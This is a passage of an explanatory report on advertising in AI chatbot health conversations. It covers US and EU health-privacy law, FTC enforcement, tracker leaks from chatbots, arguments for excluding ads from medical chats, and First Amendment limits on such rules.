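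The ethical problem is harder because researchers can't show supplement ads to people who have trouble swallowing to see whether the ads make them put off an examination. They can use invented cases instead, as *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* did to test reactions to advice that overprescribed medicine.

In this 2026 study, researchers showed people in urban India screenshots of chats instead of letting them talk to a chatbot, partly so that nobody facing a similar decision would receive the bad advice. They also explained the study to participants afterwards. But people who only imagine a symptom, such as food being stuck, miss much of the fear and pain that make real patients vulnerable.

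OpenAI could also test the effect of removing ads. Where the placement rules already allow ads in conversations about ordinary heartburn, it could withhold them from a random half of consenting users and ask all participants a few weeks later whether they had seen a doctor. The experiment would not expose anyone to extra ads. Participants would have real symptoms, and a few would develop alarm symptoms during the study.

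## What health privacy law covers and what it leaves out

The man with heartburn could tell both his doctor and ChatGPT that bread gets stuck when he swallows. A federal privacy law limits what the doctor may do with that information but usually doesn't limit what OpenAI may do with it. Several other laws partly fill the gap, but most of them work best against companies that share health information, and an assistant can use a symptom to choose an ad without sharing it.

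### Who HIPAA binds

Congress passed the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) in 1996, partly to standardise electronic billing, and its privacy rule still applies to the businesses involved in that billing. The rule covers health insurers, the clearinghouses that process claims, and doctors, hospitals and pharmacies that bill electronically. It also covers their *business associates*, the contractors that handle patient information for them. A hospital needs a patient's written authorisation before it sells the patient's records or uses them for most kinds of marketing.

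OpenAI's consumer service is none of these things, and it isn't working for the man's doctor when it answers him. HIPAA wouldn't apply even if what he types matched his medical record word for word, because the law depends on who holds the information, not on how sensitive it is. The United States also has no general privacy law. Andrew Crawford of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, pointed out in Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) that each company therefore sets its own rules for health data.

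HIPAA normally applies when a company handles records on a hospital's behalf, because the company is then a "business associate" under the law. OpenAI and Anthropic sell versions of their assistants to hospitals and insurers, separate from their consumer products (MedCity News, 2026). In September, OpenAI announced tools that let healthcare organisations connect ChatGPT to authorised patient records (Broderick, 2026). HIPAA would cover the man's symptoms if his doctor typed them into the hospital's version of ChatGPT, but it doesn't cover them when he types them at home.

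### Linked medical records

Medical records can also lose HIPAA's protection. Paubox's *ChatGPT Health launches nationwide but medical records not HIPAA protected* explains that the 21st Century Cures Act gives patients the right to move their electronic records into apps of their choice. Health in ChatGPT, which OpenAI first announced as ChatGPT Health, relies on that right. With the patient's permission, a company called b.well fetches the records. JD Supra's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Health, Connecting Medical Records to Conversational AI* concludes that HIPAA doesn't apply to the feature because OpenAI is neither a covered business nor a contractor to one.

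Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), calls this dangerous. EPIC's *OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health and quietly moved your medical records outside HIPAA* (2026) also relays the argument that OpenAI's terms now govern the data and that the company can change them at any time. However, HIPAA still protects the hospital's copy of the records, though not the copy in ChatGPT. The FTC has also long treated it as unfair for a company to weaken its privacy policy and apply the new terms to data it already holds without asking people first.

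*The Higher Floor*, a paper from b.well, the company that fetches the records, argues instead that patients gain protection when their data moves beyond HIPAA, and calls the usual warning that they lose it a misconception. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but HIPAA is weaker than many patients assume. A hospital can share records for treatment, payment and much of its own administration without asking the patient, whereas some state laws require an app to get consent for similar uses. HIPAA is much stronger on advertising, where it requires the patient's written authorisation. Whether an app's users get comparable protection depends on where they live and what the company has promised.

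OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Health* rules out using Health information for ads, and advertising isn't among the uses listed in OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026). The main ChatGPT account can't read memories created in the separate Health space. But people can also use their connected records in ordinary chats, which follow the main account's memory settings. The notice doesn't explain whether memories saved from those chats can be used to select ads.

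More patient records are likely to move to apps. In November 2026, HHS updated HIPAA to set rules for sharing records with apps, and the update should get patients their records faster, according to *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps* (Hughes, 2026). Faster access is good for patients, who often struggle to get their own records. It also means the rules outside HIPAA will matter to more people.

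### What the FTC can enforce

The main federal rule outside HIPAA is the FTC's ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. It requires a company to keep any privacy promises it makes, but doesn't otherwise require it to keep health information private.

The FTC also has a Health Breach Notification Rule for health apps and similar services that HIPAA doesn't cover. If a service holds a *personal health record*, it must tell its users and the FTC when someone obtains the information without the users' authorisation. The FTC also counts it as a breach when a company itself shares users' data without their authorisation, and it wrote that interpretation into the rule in 2024. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice, but a first violation of the breach rule can cost more than $50,000.

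Three cases show how the FTC has used these powers against health apps that shared data with advertising companies.

| Company | What the FTC alleged | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flo, a period tracker (2021) | It promised privacy but sent details of periods and pregnancies to Facebook, Google and others | No payment; must get consent before sharing health data |
| GoodRx, a drug discount service (2023) | It sent users' medicines and conditions to Facebook, Google and others without telling them | $1.5 million penalty; may not share health data for advertising |
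| BetterHelp, an online therapy service (2023) | It gave Facebook, Snapchat and others data showing who had sought therapy | $7.8 million for refunds; may not share health data for advertising |

All three companies settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. The GoodRx case was the first under the breach rule. According to the FTC, GoodRx had compiled lists of people who bought particular medicines, such as blood pressure drugs, and uploaded their contact details to Facebook to show them health ads. BetterHelp had scrambled, or *hashed*, its customers' email addresses before uploading them, but Facebook could still match them to its users by hashing its own users' addresses in the same way.

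Health in ChatGPT probably counts as a personal health record, because it can combine records from several sources and the user controls it. An ordinary chat about heartburn fits the definition less well. If OpenAI uses that chat to choose an ad without sharing it with the advertiser, there may be no unauthorised disclosure to trigger the breach rule.

The remaining possible claim is deception, where OpenAI's own statements matter most. Its help page rules out ads in more health conversations than its ad policies do. If ads appear under ordinary health questions, the FTC could argue that the help page misled people. The FTC would find it harder to bring such a case against a company that had made no promises about ads.

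### Washington's law and its imitators

Washington State's My Health My Data Act, most of which took effect in March 2024, comes closest to covering what HIPAA leaves out. It protects information that a company can link to a person and that identifies the person's past, present or future health, including conclusions the company draws from other data. A company needs consent to collect such information unless it needs the information to provide what the person asked for. To sell it, the company needs a signed authorisation, which expires after a year.

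The Act defines "collect" to include inferring and processing. ChatGPT needs the man's symptoms to answer his question, so it can process them to do that without separate consent. Choosing an ad isn't necessary to answer him, so on a straightforward reading OpenAI would need his consent to use the symptoms for that, and accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent. Without that consent, a contextual ad beneath a question about heartburn could break Washington's law even if no advertiser learned anything.

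OpenAI acknowledges in its health notice that this Act and a similar one in Nevada may protect some of what people provide through its Health features. But the Act does not distinguish between a symptom typed in the Health space and one typed elsewhere in ChatGPT.

Both Washington residents and the state's attorney general can sue under the Act. The first private lawsuit, filed against Amazon in February 2025, was about location data from phone apps, so it offers little guidance on chat advertising. Only the state can enforce Nevada's law. Connecticut has added health data to its general privacy law, and Utah has rules for mental-health chatbots. People in many other states have much less protection.

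### The verdict against Meta

Flo's users also sued, and their case went further than the FTC's. Flo had built Meta's software into its app to measure how people used it. When a user entered something, the software could send Meta a short label for the event, such as "R_PREGNANCY_WEEK_CHOSEN". Meta could learn from that label that a woman was pregnant without receiving a medical record.

In August 2025, a federal jury in San Francisco found Meta liable under the California Invasion of Privacy Act, a 1967 wiretapping law. The jury found that Meta had deliberately used an electronic device to record or eavesdrop on the users' communications, that the users reasonably expected privacy, and that Meta didn't have their consent. Google had settled for $48 million and Flo for $8 million. The law allows $5,000 per violation, so damages could be very large, but the jury did not decide how much Meta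 owed. Meta has contested the verdict.

The verdict matters for AI assistants because the wiretapping law isn't limited to health companies or medical records. The verdict also held the company that received the data responsible, even though Flo had chosen to install the software. The law would be much harder to use against OpenAI for reading messages people send to ChatGPT, since OpenAI is the intended recipient.

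### Health data in Europe

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects health data regardless of what kind of business holds it. It puts this data in a special category that companies may not process without a specific justification. For advertising, the only realistic justification is the person's explicit consent. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

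European courts also read "health data" broadly. In October 2024, the EU's highest court ruled in *Lindenapotheke* that the details people give when they order pharmacy-only medicines online are health data, even if the medicine needs no prescription and might be for someone else. By that reasoning, a message to an AI assistant about heartburn is almost certainly health data too.

This may help explain why OpenAI didn't initially offer personalised ads in the European Economic Area (EEA) or Switzerland. It extended ads to 31 European markets in August 2026 (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026, *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*). Leaving out personalisation doesn't entirely remove the legal problem, because a system that reads a chat about heartburn to place an ad for cookware is still processing health data for advertising.

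A second European law, the Digital Services Act, bans online platforms from targeting ads with profiles based on health data, even with consent. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August. The ban is in the part of the Act written for platforms, so it may not apply to ChatGPT, and protection would then have to come from the GDPR.

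### Three ways a symptom can reach advertising

People who worry that an assistant "shares their health data with advertisers" may mean any of three things. The laws above and OpenAI's promises apply differently to each.

| Flow | What happens to the man's heartburn | OpenAI's position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure | An advertiser receives his chat | Says it never does this |
| Targeting | OpenAI uses his chat to choose an ad, and the advertiser sees only totals | Does this, except in conversations its rules close |
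| Inference | He clicks, and the advertiser works out what he was discussing | Forbids advertisers to do this |

OpenAI tells users that advertisers never receive their chats, memories, names, email addresses or IP addresses. This is a strong promise about disclosure, but it doesn't cover the other two flows.

### What a click reveals

Suppose a supplement seller gives OpenAI a single context hint, "heartburn after meals". OpenAI shows the ad in 9,000 conversations about reflux and, because hints are loose, in 1,000 about other things. If 2% of the first group and 1% of the second click on it, the seller gets 180 visitors from reflux conversations and 10 from the rest:

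180 / (180 + 10) ≈ 95%

Some of those 180 will have been asking for a relative. If one in five were, about 76% of all the visitors have reflux themselves. These numbers are invented, but the result doesn't depend much on them, because the matching is meant to bring in people with the right problem.

At this point the seller knows only that somebody's browser has arrived from a ChatGPT ad. The landing page's address can contain a tag that identifies the campaign, as is common in online advertising. When the man enters his name and email address to place an order, the seller can link him to the condition he probably has. OpenAI has sent the seller only totals and has kept its promise about disclosure.

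This inference hardly matters for a reflux supplement, since buying it reveals much the same thing, but it matters more when the product is general. A company selling health insurance might run one campaign in conversations about heartburn and another in conversations about memory loss, with both leading to the same page. Someone who arrives from the second and asks for a quote has revealed that they were in a conversation about memory loss, which isn't on the form. Most American health insurers aren't allowed to turn people away for existing illnesses, but sellers of short-term plans are.

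OpenAI's *Ad Tools Terms* (2026) appear to forbid this. Advertisers may not use data from OpenAI's advertising services to identify its users or to infer sensitive information about anyone. But the inference happens on the advertiser's own computers, where OpenAI can't see it. The same terms also cover tools that can tailor an ad's wording to the user's conversation. Advertisers may not use these tools to reveal private information about a user, but a click reveals more when the ad fits the conversation more closely.

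Advertisers can also send information to OpenAI. According to *Ads*, OpenAI's page for developers, the company offers them a *pixel*, which is website code that reports what visitors do there, and a second tool that sends the reports from the advertiser's own servers. Blocking software in the visitor's browser can stop the pixel but not the server reports. Under OpenAI's *Conversion Terms* (2026), the data can include email addresses, phone numbers, site visits and purchases, and OpenAI may use it to build audiences for the advertiser and to improve its own products. OpenAI's privacy policy doesn't specify which categories of purchase the data covers, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data*.

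The terms prohibit advertisers from sending anything that could identify a person's physical or mental health. That covers most of what a health advertiser would want to measure. Sending an email address attached to an order for reflux capsules or an appointment at a swallowing clinic would seem to break the rule. An advertiser could probably report that someone visited its home page, but not much more.

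The advertiser is responsible for getting this right and also agrees to cover OpenAI's legal costs if someone sues over the data. Such lawsuits have begun in retail. Levine (2026), in *Brilliant Earth Tracking Lawsuit Names OpenAI Pixel*, reports that a proposed class action accuses the jeweller Brilliant Earth of letting OpenAI, Meta, Google and TikTok collect shoppers' identities and purchases through tracking code. The court hasn't certified a class. The same code on a clinic's website would collect far more sensitive information.

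HIPAA binds hospitals even when they advertise. In 2022, HHS told them that using a tracker to record who visits a public web page about a particular illness could fall under HIPAA. A federal court in Texas struck down that part of the guidance in June 2024. The man's visit to a hospital's page about reflux is therefore probably outside HIPAA, but once he books an appointment, the hospital must protect what it knows about him. A supplement seller has no such duty under HIPAA, no matter how much he tells it.

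### From Monday's chat to Tuesday's ad

On Monday, the man tells ChatGPT about his trouble swallowing. OpenAI's system detects a sensitive health conversation and shows no ad. ChatGPT saves a memory that he has reflux. On Tuesday, he asks for a pasta recipe, and an ad for a reflux supplement appears beneath it.

OpenAI's published rules don't clearly prevent this. The placement rules in its ad policies apply to the conversation in which an ad appears, and a request for a recipe can carry ads. If he has ad personalisation and memory on, his past chats and memories can influence which ad he sees, according to the help page, which lists no exception for health. The statement that advertisers never receive health information doesn't rule this out either, because the seller doesn't need any. OpenAI may filter out health topics in practice, as it says it does for connected medical records, but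 neither page contains such a rule for symptoms that people type in.

An ad carried over to a later chat could be worse than one in the original chat. On Monday the assistant told him to get examined soon, and that advice could have counteracted an ad shown below it. If the ad appears below Tuesday's answer about pasta instead, he would see it while still deciding whether to book an appointment, with nothing beside it to suggest that he should. Someone looking at the recipe over his shoulder might also learn about a condition he hadn't mentioned to them.

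He can prevent this if he knows about ChatGPT's settings, which have one switch for personalised ads and another for using past chats and memory to choose them. He can also see and delete the topics the ad system has recorded, though OpenAI may keep the data for up to 30 days afterwards. Deleting the topics doesn't delete Monday's chat, so if he leaves the switches on, the system could presumably draw on that chat again. Using a Temporary Chat would also have avoided the problem.

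Google distinguishes more clearly between ads that respond to a search and ads that follow a person elsewhere because of an illness. It prohibits advertisers from targeting people based on sensitive health conditions. Its *Update to the Personalized advertising policy (May 2025)* (2025) kept that prohibition but exempted material meant for health professionals. A search for heartburn can still bring up an ad for a heartburn remedy, because that ad responds to the search. ChatGPT's rules are nearly the reverse, since they restrict ads inside a sensitive conversation but don't expressly restrict what OpenAI does with that conversation afterwards.

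Meta uses conversations with Meta AI to target ads but promises to leave health out, a more explicit commitment than anything OpenAI says about past chats. Meta initially left the European Union and Britain out of this ad targeting altogether. The promise depends on software recognising health topics, and the software might mistake a complaint about bread getting stuck in the throat for a conversation about food. Outsiders can't easily check whether Meta keeps the promise, because an ad for antacids on Instagram could have many causes.

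### What researchers found leaving the chat window

In 2026, researchers also found evidence that information from chats reached advertising companies directly. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues say that ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Perplexity share data with companies such as Meta, Google and TikTok. They cite two studies for this, which support rather different claims.

The list of four assistants matches the work of IMDEA Networks, a research institute in Madrid. Its report *Your conversations with AI may not be as private as you think* (6 May 2026) said that information such as chat titles and web addresses could reach trackers, code that other companies supply to measure visits or ads. The researchers objected that users got too little information and that the sharing had no clear legal basis under the GDPR. In *LeakyLM*, ndurner replied that the report was more dramatic than its evidence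 justified. The researchers had no evidence that a tracker had read a conversation, and an address gives access to a chat only if the chat is open to anyone with the link. Access through the address was a real risk for Grok and some versions of Perplexity, but not for ChatGPT or Claude.

In an earlier and broader study, *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) typed "pregnancy test near me" into 20 popular chatbots in April and recorded what each web page sent out. Seventeen contacted at least one outside company, and 15 sent outside companies the chat's web address or an identifier for it. Only three, Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn, sent readable text from the conversation to Microsoft Clarity, a service that records what visitors see on a page. ChatGPT sent an identifier for the chat but not the question. Where chatbots offered private chats, the researchers found no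 outside company receiving the content of those chats or the user's identity.

The most detailed evidence came in October from *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026), which tested 42 chatbots between 6 and 20 May and continued each session beyond the first question. The longer sessions mattered because many chatbots write a short title for each conversation and put it in the page's title, where a shop would put "Men's running shoes". A tracker built for shops reads the page title and sends it to the company that runs the tracker. When someone returns to an old chat, the page title changes, and the tracker sends the new title too. If the chat were called "Heartburn and trouble swallowing", the company would receive those symptoms.

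Twenty-one of the 42 chatbots sent titles to trackers, and nine sent the user's exact words. Of the 13 general-purpose chatbots that leaked, 11 also sent the user's email address to a tracker, and in eight cases the same company received both the leaked text and the address. Only one of the seven specialised health chatbots leaked, a companion mode of the chatbot iAsk, but it sent Google both the user's words and an email address. The test message for health chatbots described anxiety and an interest in medication.

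ChatGPT was among the chatbots that leaked page titles. Meta received the title and Google received the email address, so neither had both. OpenAI and xAI, which makes Grok, had removed these trackers before the study came out. Bekos and colleagues tested each chatbot only a few times, from one American location, and accepted all cookies. They can show that the data left the page, but not what anyone did with it. They attribute the leaks more to carelessness than to design, since the companies had installed ordinary tracking tools without considering what a page title contains.

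OpenAI sends some data to advertising companies to promote ChatGPT. It says on a help page that this data can include hashed email addresses, IP addresses and whether someone signed up for the free plan, but not conversations. According to *OpenAI Enables Marketing Cookies by Default for Free ChatGPT Users*, a WIRED report, OpenAI's old privacy policy said the company did no targeted advertising as state laws define it, while the new policy says this depends on the user's choices. Users can opt out under "Marketing Privacy" in their settings.

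A ChatGPT user has sued over the earlier tracking, claiming that OpenAI disclosed her queries to Meta and Google. In August, OpenAI asked a federal judge in California to dismiss the case, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). OpenAI argued that she had consented, because its terms and privacy policy told users that their prompts might go to third parties. That may be a good legal defence, but someone who had read on OpenAI's help pages that it keeps conversations private from advertisers wouldn't expect their prompts to be shared this way.

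## Whether to keep advertising out of medical conversations altogether

OpenAI closes some medical conversations to advertising and leaves others open. An argument for closing all of them goes like this:

1. Someone who describes symptoms wants advice, not goods.
2. That person is often frightened, in pain or in a hurry.
3. They can't check the answer they get, or the claims in an ad beside it.
4. An ad gives them little that a good answer wouldn't.
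5. If all this is true, ads in medical conversations do more harm than good, so companies should keep them out.

### Advice and goods

Many people who ask for advice also want to buy something, such as someone who asks which antacid is cheaper. Advertising has long appeared alongside medical advice. Medical journals and many waiting rooms carry drug ads, and few patients who see a poster conclude that the advertiser has paid to influence their doctor's advice.

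Unlike a waiting-room poster, which is the same for everyone, an ad card can respond to what the patient has just told the assistant, and the assistant's owner earns money from it. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI over ads, wrote that ChatGPT's users had created "an archive of human candor that has no precedent". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer*, Hitzig thinks they were so open partly because they believed the assistant had no hidden agenda. The case for keeping ads out is stronger when it rests on this openness, because people tell an assistant things they wouldn't tell a shop, even if they would happily buy an antacid.

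### Vulnerable people

In *Advertising to the distressed*, an April 2026 article on a BMJ blog, Gross and van Kolfschooten object most to the timing of the ads. They worry that companies will detect distress in a chat and use it to target people when they are least able to resist. Someone who discusses insomnia might later see ads for sleep supplements or expensive therapy apps, and someone unhappy with their body might see ads for cosmetic procedures.

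These are examples of what could happen, not measurements. Most involve ads that appear after the original conversation, which a rule covering only that conversation wouldn't stop.

Most people with a health question are not in distress, as defenders of ads can point out. A runner with a sore knee can cope with an ad for a knee brace, and treating every patient as helpless is condescending. But the ad system can't reliably distinguish the runner from someone who is terrified, and the runner loses very little if the ad doesn't appear, so the case for keeping ads out doesn't depend on most people being vulnerable.

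### Checking the answer

People find it hard to use an assistant's medical advice well. Digitalis, a digital agency, describes a University of Oxford study in which models working alone identified medical conditions nearly 95% of the time, but the figure fell below 35% when people used them. Participants left out important details, and the models misinterpreted vague messages. Sometimes the right diagnosis appeared in the conversation and the person didn't recognise it. Newer models have more medical knowledge, but that may not help someone who doesn't think to mention a symptom.

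Disclaimers may not help much. *Emerging shadow health systems*, an article on European regulation, warns that people may rely on a chatbot's personalised, confident replies as clinical advice even when the company says they aren't.

The best reply to the concern that users can't check the assistant's answer is that patients can't fully check a doctor's advice either, and that ChatGPT's users can at least ask the assistant about an ad, which television viewers can't do. Users' inability to check the answer also doesn't show that an ad makes things worse.

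Advertising can make things worse when the answer is already wrong. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), an editorial in the journal *eClinicalMedicine*, describes a study of Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Llama that found inappropriate reassurance. One answer suggested that heartburn was probably harmless without considering the patient's history. A supplement ad beneath that answer would seem to confirm it.

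### What an ad can add

The same editorial weakens the fourth premise, which assumes that the answer is good. If the assistant wrongly tells the man with heartburn not to worry, a hospital ad that mentions trouble swallowing could be the best advice on his screen. Digitalis also reports a test of ChatGPT's health feature on 60 realistic cases. The feature recommended staying at home or booking a routine appointment in more than half of the cases that needed emergency care. An advertiser may also know things the assistant doesn't, for example that a clinic opened last month and has appointments on Thursday.

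However, the auction doesn't favour ads that correct the answer, and a conversation that has settled on harmless reflux will tend to attract ads for reflux products. The clinic's appointment times would be just as useful if the clinic hadn't paid, and the assistant could look them up when the man asks where to go. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* similarly welcomes shopping and booking that the user starts, but not promotion that an advertiser starts.

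Wu and Bao offer a way to state how much an ad may cost the user. If *U* measures how useful an answer is, they require:

*U*(with ad) ≥ *α* × *U*(without ad)

where *α* is a number above 0 and no higher than 1. They wrote this for in-answer promotion, but it also makes sense for everything on the screen. An *α* of 0.95 might be acceptable for a recipe. In a conversation about symptoms, the company would have to explain why a patient should accept medical help that is 5% less useful. With *α* at 1, a hospital ad could still qualify, but a supplement ad that delays an examination couldn't.

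The argument for keeping advertising out is fairly strong when someone describes their own symptoms. It is weaker when someone only compares the prices of two antacids, because they want a product and have disclosed very little.

### What the ads pay for

The main case for ads is that they pay for free access. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) says that ads let more people use its tools "with fewer usage limits or without having to pay". Digitalis reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in a dispute with Anthropic that OpenAI had to serve "billions of people who can't pay for subscriptions".

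Free access to AI assistants matters for health because people who can't afford a subscription often can't afford a doctor either. But according to Deakin University's *Why ads in AI were always likely* (2026), OpenAI expects to burn $115 billion over five years. Reuters Institute's *Advertising was always going to come for AI chatbots* argues that, with costs this high, the remaining question is how the ads will work.

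Subscriptions don't solve the access problem. OpenAI's cheapest subscription, Go, costs $8 a month in the United States and still carries ads, so people have to pay more than that to avoid them.

The free plan without ads is closer to a solution. OpenAI may remove some tools from the plan, such as image generation, which someone asking about heartburn can do without. But the plan also allows fewer messages, and the man didn't mention trouble swallowing until his third. He would also have to know about the option and choose it before he needed it.

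Showing ads only in other conversations would keep nearly all of the money. Fortune's *OpenAI to begin putting ads in ChatGPT* (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI expected "low billions" of dollars from ads this year. Suppose that means $3 billion, that health makes up 10% of conversations, as in the Rutgers study, and that every subject earns the same:

$3,000,000,000 × 0.10 = $300,000,000

Losing $300 million a year in ad revenue would come to 25 cents for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, or about 63 cents if a health conversation were worth three times as much as any other. The loss will probably grow with ad revenue, and a strict system would also block ads in some other conversations by mistake. Even so, $300 million is little more than 1% of the $23 billion a year that OpenAI expects to burn. Funding free access is a good reason to have ads in ChatGPT, but it doesn't justify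 placing them beneath questions about symptoms.

Two other arguments for ads are that they bring untreated people to care, as some television drug ads did, and that they can point people to a helpful clinic or test. Both arguments are weaker when someone is already asking for help, and more medical visits are not always better. *Emerging shadow health systems* warns that precautionary appointments for mild symptoms add pressure to stretched health services. Ads for tests and clinics could also add to that pressure.

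### What advertising does to the company

Anthropic and Hitzig are less concerned about any single ad than about what advertising will do to the company over time.

Anthropic gives the example of a user who has trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would explore possible causes, such as stress and habits. An assistant with ads also has to consider whether the conversation is a chance to sell something. Anthropic argues that even ads shown separately from the answer give the company an incentive to keep people chatting, when the most useful conversation may be a short one. It acknowledges that opt-in ads might avoid some of these problems, but expects advertising to expand once a company depends on the revenue.

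Hitzig thinks so too, although SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) notes that she doesn't consider ads bad in themselves. She left OpenAI on 9 February, the day the test began. She expected the company's first ads to follow its principles, but feared that later ones wouldn't because of the "economic engine" it was building. She compared it to Facebook, which she says weakened its early privacy promises under pressure from advertising. In place of ads, she suggested independent oversight bodies with real power over data, data cooperatives, and using revenue from business customers to pay for free users.

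Part of this forecast came true quickly. By April, OpenAI had stopped blocking ads by default in conversations about medical advice. This changed where ads appear, but there is no evidence that OpenAI has broken its promise about answers.

OpenAI says it puts trust ahead of revenue. In March it reported that ads had no effect on its measures of consumer trust and that people rarely dismissed them. This is some evidence that users tolerate the ads, but it doesn't show that the ads are good for them, since people also don't dismiss an ad when they haven't noticed it or when it has persuaded them.

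Anthropic also has a commercial interest in this debate. It earns its money from businesses and subscribers, and it has used its promise to keep Claude free of ads in its advertising. Digitalis reports that Claude's daily users rose by 11% in the week after Anthropic's Super Bowl commercials. Anthropic concedes that its choice has drawbacks and that other companies "might reasonably reach different conclusions". It also says it would be open about its reasons if it had to revisit the decision, so the promise is no more permanent than OpenAI's rules. Claude's free version shows that a company can offer a free assistant without ads, though not that it could do so for a billion people.

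Advertisers take a different view. Snyder's *Advertising in AI Chatbots*, written for the advertising industry group NAI, discusses how to advertise in chatbots responsibly and notes that some of the world's largest agency groups joined OpenAI's test. Health marketers are interested in the same conversations that critics want to close to ads, as Horst's list of promising moments showed. Senator Markey's office (2026) warned Altman in January that ads could deceive users and exploit their emotional connection with the chatbot.

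Keeping ads out of medical conversations alone wouldn't remove the incentives that worry Anthropic and Hitzig. The same model answers questions about heartburn and about holidays, so if ad revenue shaped its answers about holidays, it could also affect its answers about heartburn. Exclusion might even give OpenAI a reason to use a cheaper model or a lower message limit for medical questions, because those conversations would cost it money and earn nothing from ads. Anthropic and Hitzig's argument therefore supports an assistant with no ads at all, and the case for excluding ads only from medical conversations has to rest mainly on how they affect patients.

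### How much room the First Amendment leaves

Any company can keep ads out of its own product. A law requiring companies to do so would have to comply with the First Amendment, which limits how the government can regulate speech, including advertising.

The Supreme Court extended this protection to ordinary advertising in 1976, when it struck down Virginia's ban on pharmacists advertising prescription drug prices. Zywicki relies on this case to oppose the FDA's broadcasting plan, and fears that such rules would give politicians a template for restricting other lawful industries they dislike.

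Courts now mostly use a test from *Central Hudson* (1980), in which the Court struck down New York's ban on ads that encouraged people to use more electricity. The test has four questions:

1. Is the advertising truthful and about something legal? If not, the government can ban it.
2. Does the government have a substantial interest in restricting it?
3. Does the restriction directly advance that interest?
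4. Does the restriction go further than necessary? Later cases require a reasonable fit, not a perfect one.

Suppose a state prohibited all paid ads in conversations where people describe their own symptoms. Most of the ads would pass the first question, because supplements and hospital visits are legal and the ads needn't be false. But a court could find in-answer promotion misleading if it hides who paid for it, so a state could probably ban that easily. The state would also have a strong answer to the second question, since courts accept health and privacy as substantial interests.

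A state that banned ads from medical conversations would have difficulty proving that they cause harm. In *Edenfield v. Fane* (1993), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida rule that stopped accountants from approaching potential clients in person, because the state had no real evidence of harm. Nobody has run an experiment on whether ads in a chat delay medical care. A state could cite the Princeton experiments and the Lancet study, but the experiments involved books and the study tested models instead of patients.

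On the fourth question, the ad companies would propose milder remedies, such as clearer labels or a ban that starts only when someone mentions an alarm symptom. The state could answer that labels had little effect in the Princeton study and that software may miss the symptom.

The drug-marketing cases, and a few others about where and when companies may advertise, show which kinds of rule tend to survive.

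| Case | What the rule restricted | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy* (1976) | Ads for prescription drug prices | Struck down |
| *Florida Bar v. Went For It* (1995) | Lawyers' letters to accident victims and their families within 30 days | Upheld |
| *Lorillard v. Reilly* (2001) | Outdoor ads for cigars and smokeless tobacco within 1,000 feet of schools and playgrounds | Struck down |
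| *Thompson v. Western States* (2002) | Pharmacies' ads for particular drugs they mixed themselves | Struck down |
| *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) | Use of doctors' prescribing records to market drugs | Struck down |

*Western States* is the biggest obstacle to a ban on content. Congress had let pharmacies mix drugs for individual patients without FDA approval, as long as they didn't advertise particular drugs. The Court ruled 5–4 that the government should have tried rules that didn't restrict speech, such as a limit on quantities. It also rejected the idea that the government could keep truthful information from patients because they might make bad decisions with it. A law against supplement ads in chatbots would face the same objections.

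A placement rule has a better precedent in *Florida Bar*, another five-to-four decision. Florida made lawyers wait 30 days before writing to people who had just been injured or bereaved. The Court accepted that this protected the recipients' privacy at a painful time, and noted that lawyers had many other ways to advertise. A rule for medical conversations would also be limited to a particular moment, and a supplement seller could still advertise on television, in search results and beneath ChatGPT's recipes. But the Florida Bar had survey evidence that the letters upset people, and a state would need something comparable.

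Courts can also strike down rules about where ads appear. The tobacco rule in *Lorillard* was partly about location, but by one estimate it covered around 90% of the three largest cities in Massachusetts, which left adults with too few places to see the ads. A rule that banned ads from every conversation mentioning food, sleep or exercise might have the same problem, so a state would be wise to limit the ban to conversations about personal symptoms and illnesses.

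The Vermont law in *Sorrell* mainly restricted the use of individual doctors' prescribing records for marketing, while leaving others free to use them. The Court objected that Vermont had singled out speech the state disliked, and suggested that a broader privacy law with only a few narrow exceptions might be easier to defend. A law that lets an AI company use chats for many purposes but not for advertising could be open to the same objection. Its defenders could reply that chats contain patients' own secrets, whereas Vermont's records were about doctors' professional decisions.

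On balance, a narrow rule about where ads may appear is easier to defend than a ban on what they may promote, but the state would need better evidence than exists now.

### Utah's law on mental-health chatbots

Utah has restricted advertising in mental health chatbots since 7 May 2025, when HB 452 took effect. The law is now in the Utah Code as *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025). A company may advertise a product in a conversation only if the chatbot clearly identifies the ad and discloses any sponsorship or business relationship behind it. The company may not use what the person types to decide whether to show an ad, which product to advertise or how to present it. The only exception is that it may use what the person types to decide whether to show an ad for the chatbot itself.

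A company can be fined up to $2,500 for each violation. The chatbot may still recommend that someone see a therapist, even a particular one.

Utah permits ads but forbids targeting them based on what users say. In practice this probably rules out most in-answer promotion, since a model uses the person's words when it works a product into its reply. But the rule leaves a gap for specialised services. An app for people with insomnia could show every user the same ad for a sleep supplement without using anything they typed, because choosing the app has already revealed the problem.

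The law applies only to chatbots that hold conversations like those with a therapist, and that either claim to help with mental health conditions or would lead a reasonable person to believe they can. It does not cover a conversation about heartburn, and it is unclear when a general assistant like ChatGPT meets the definition.

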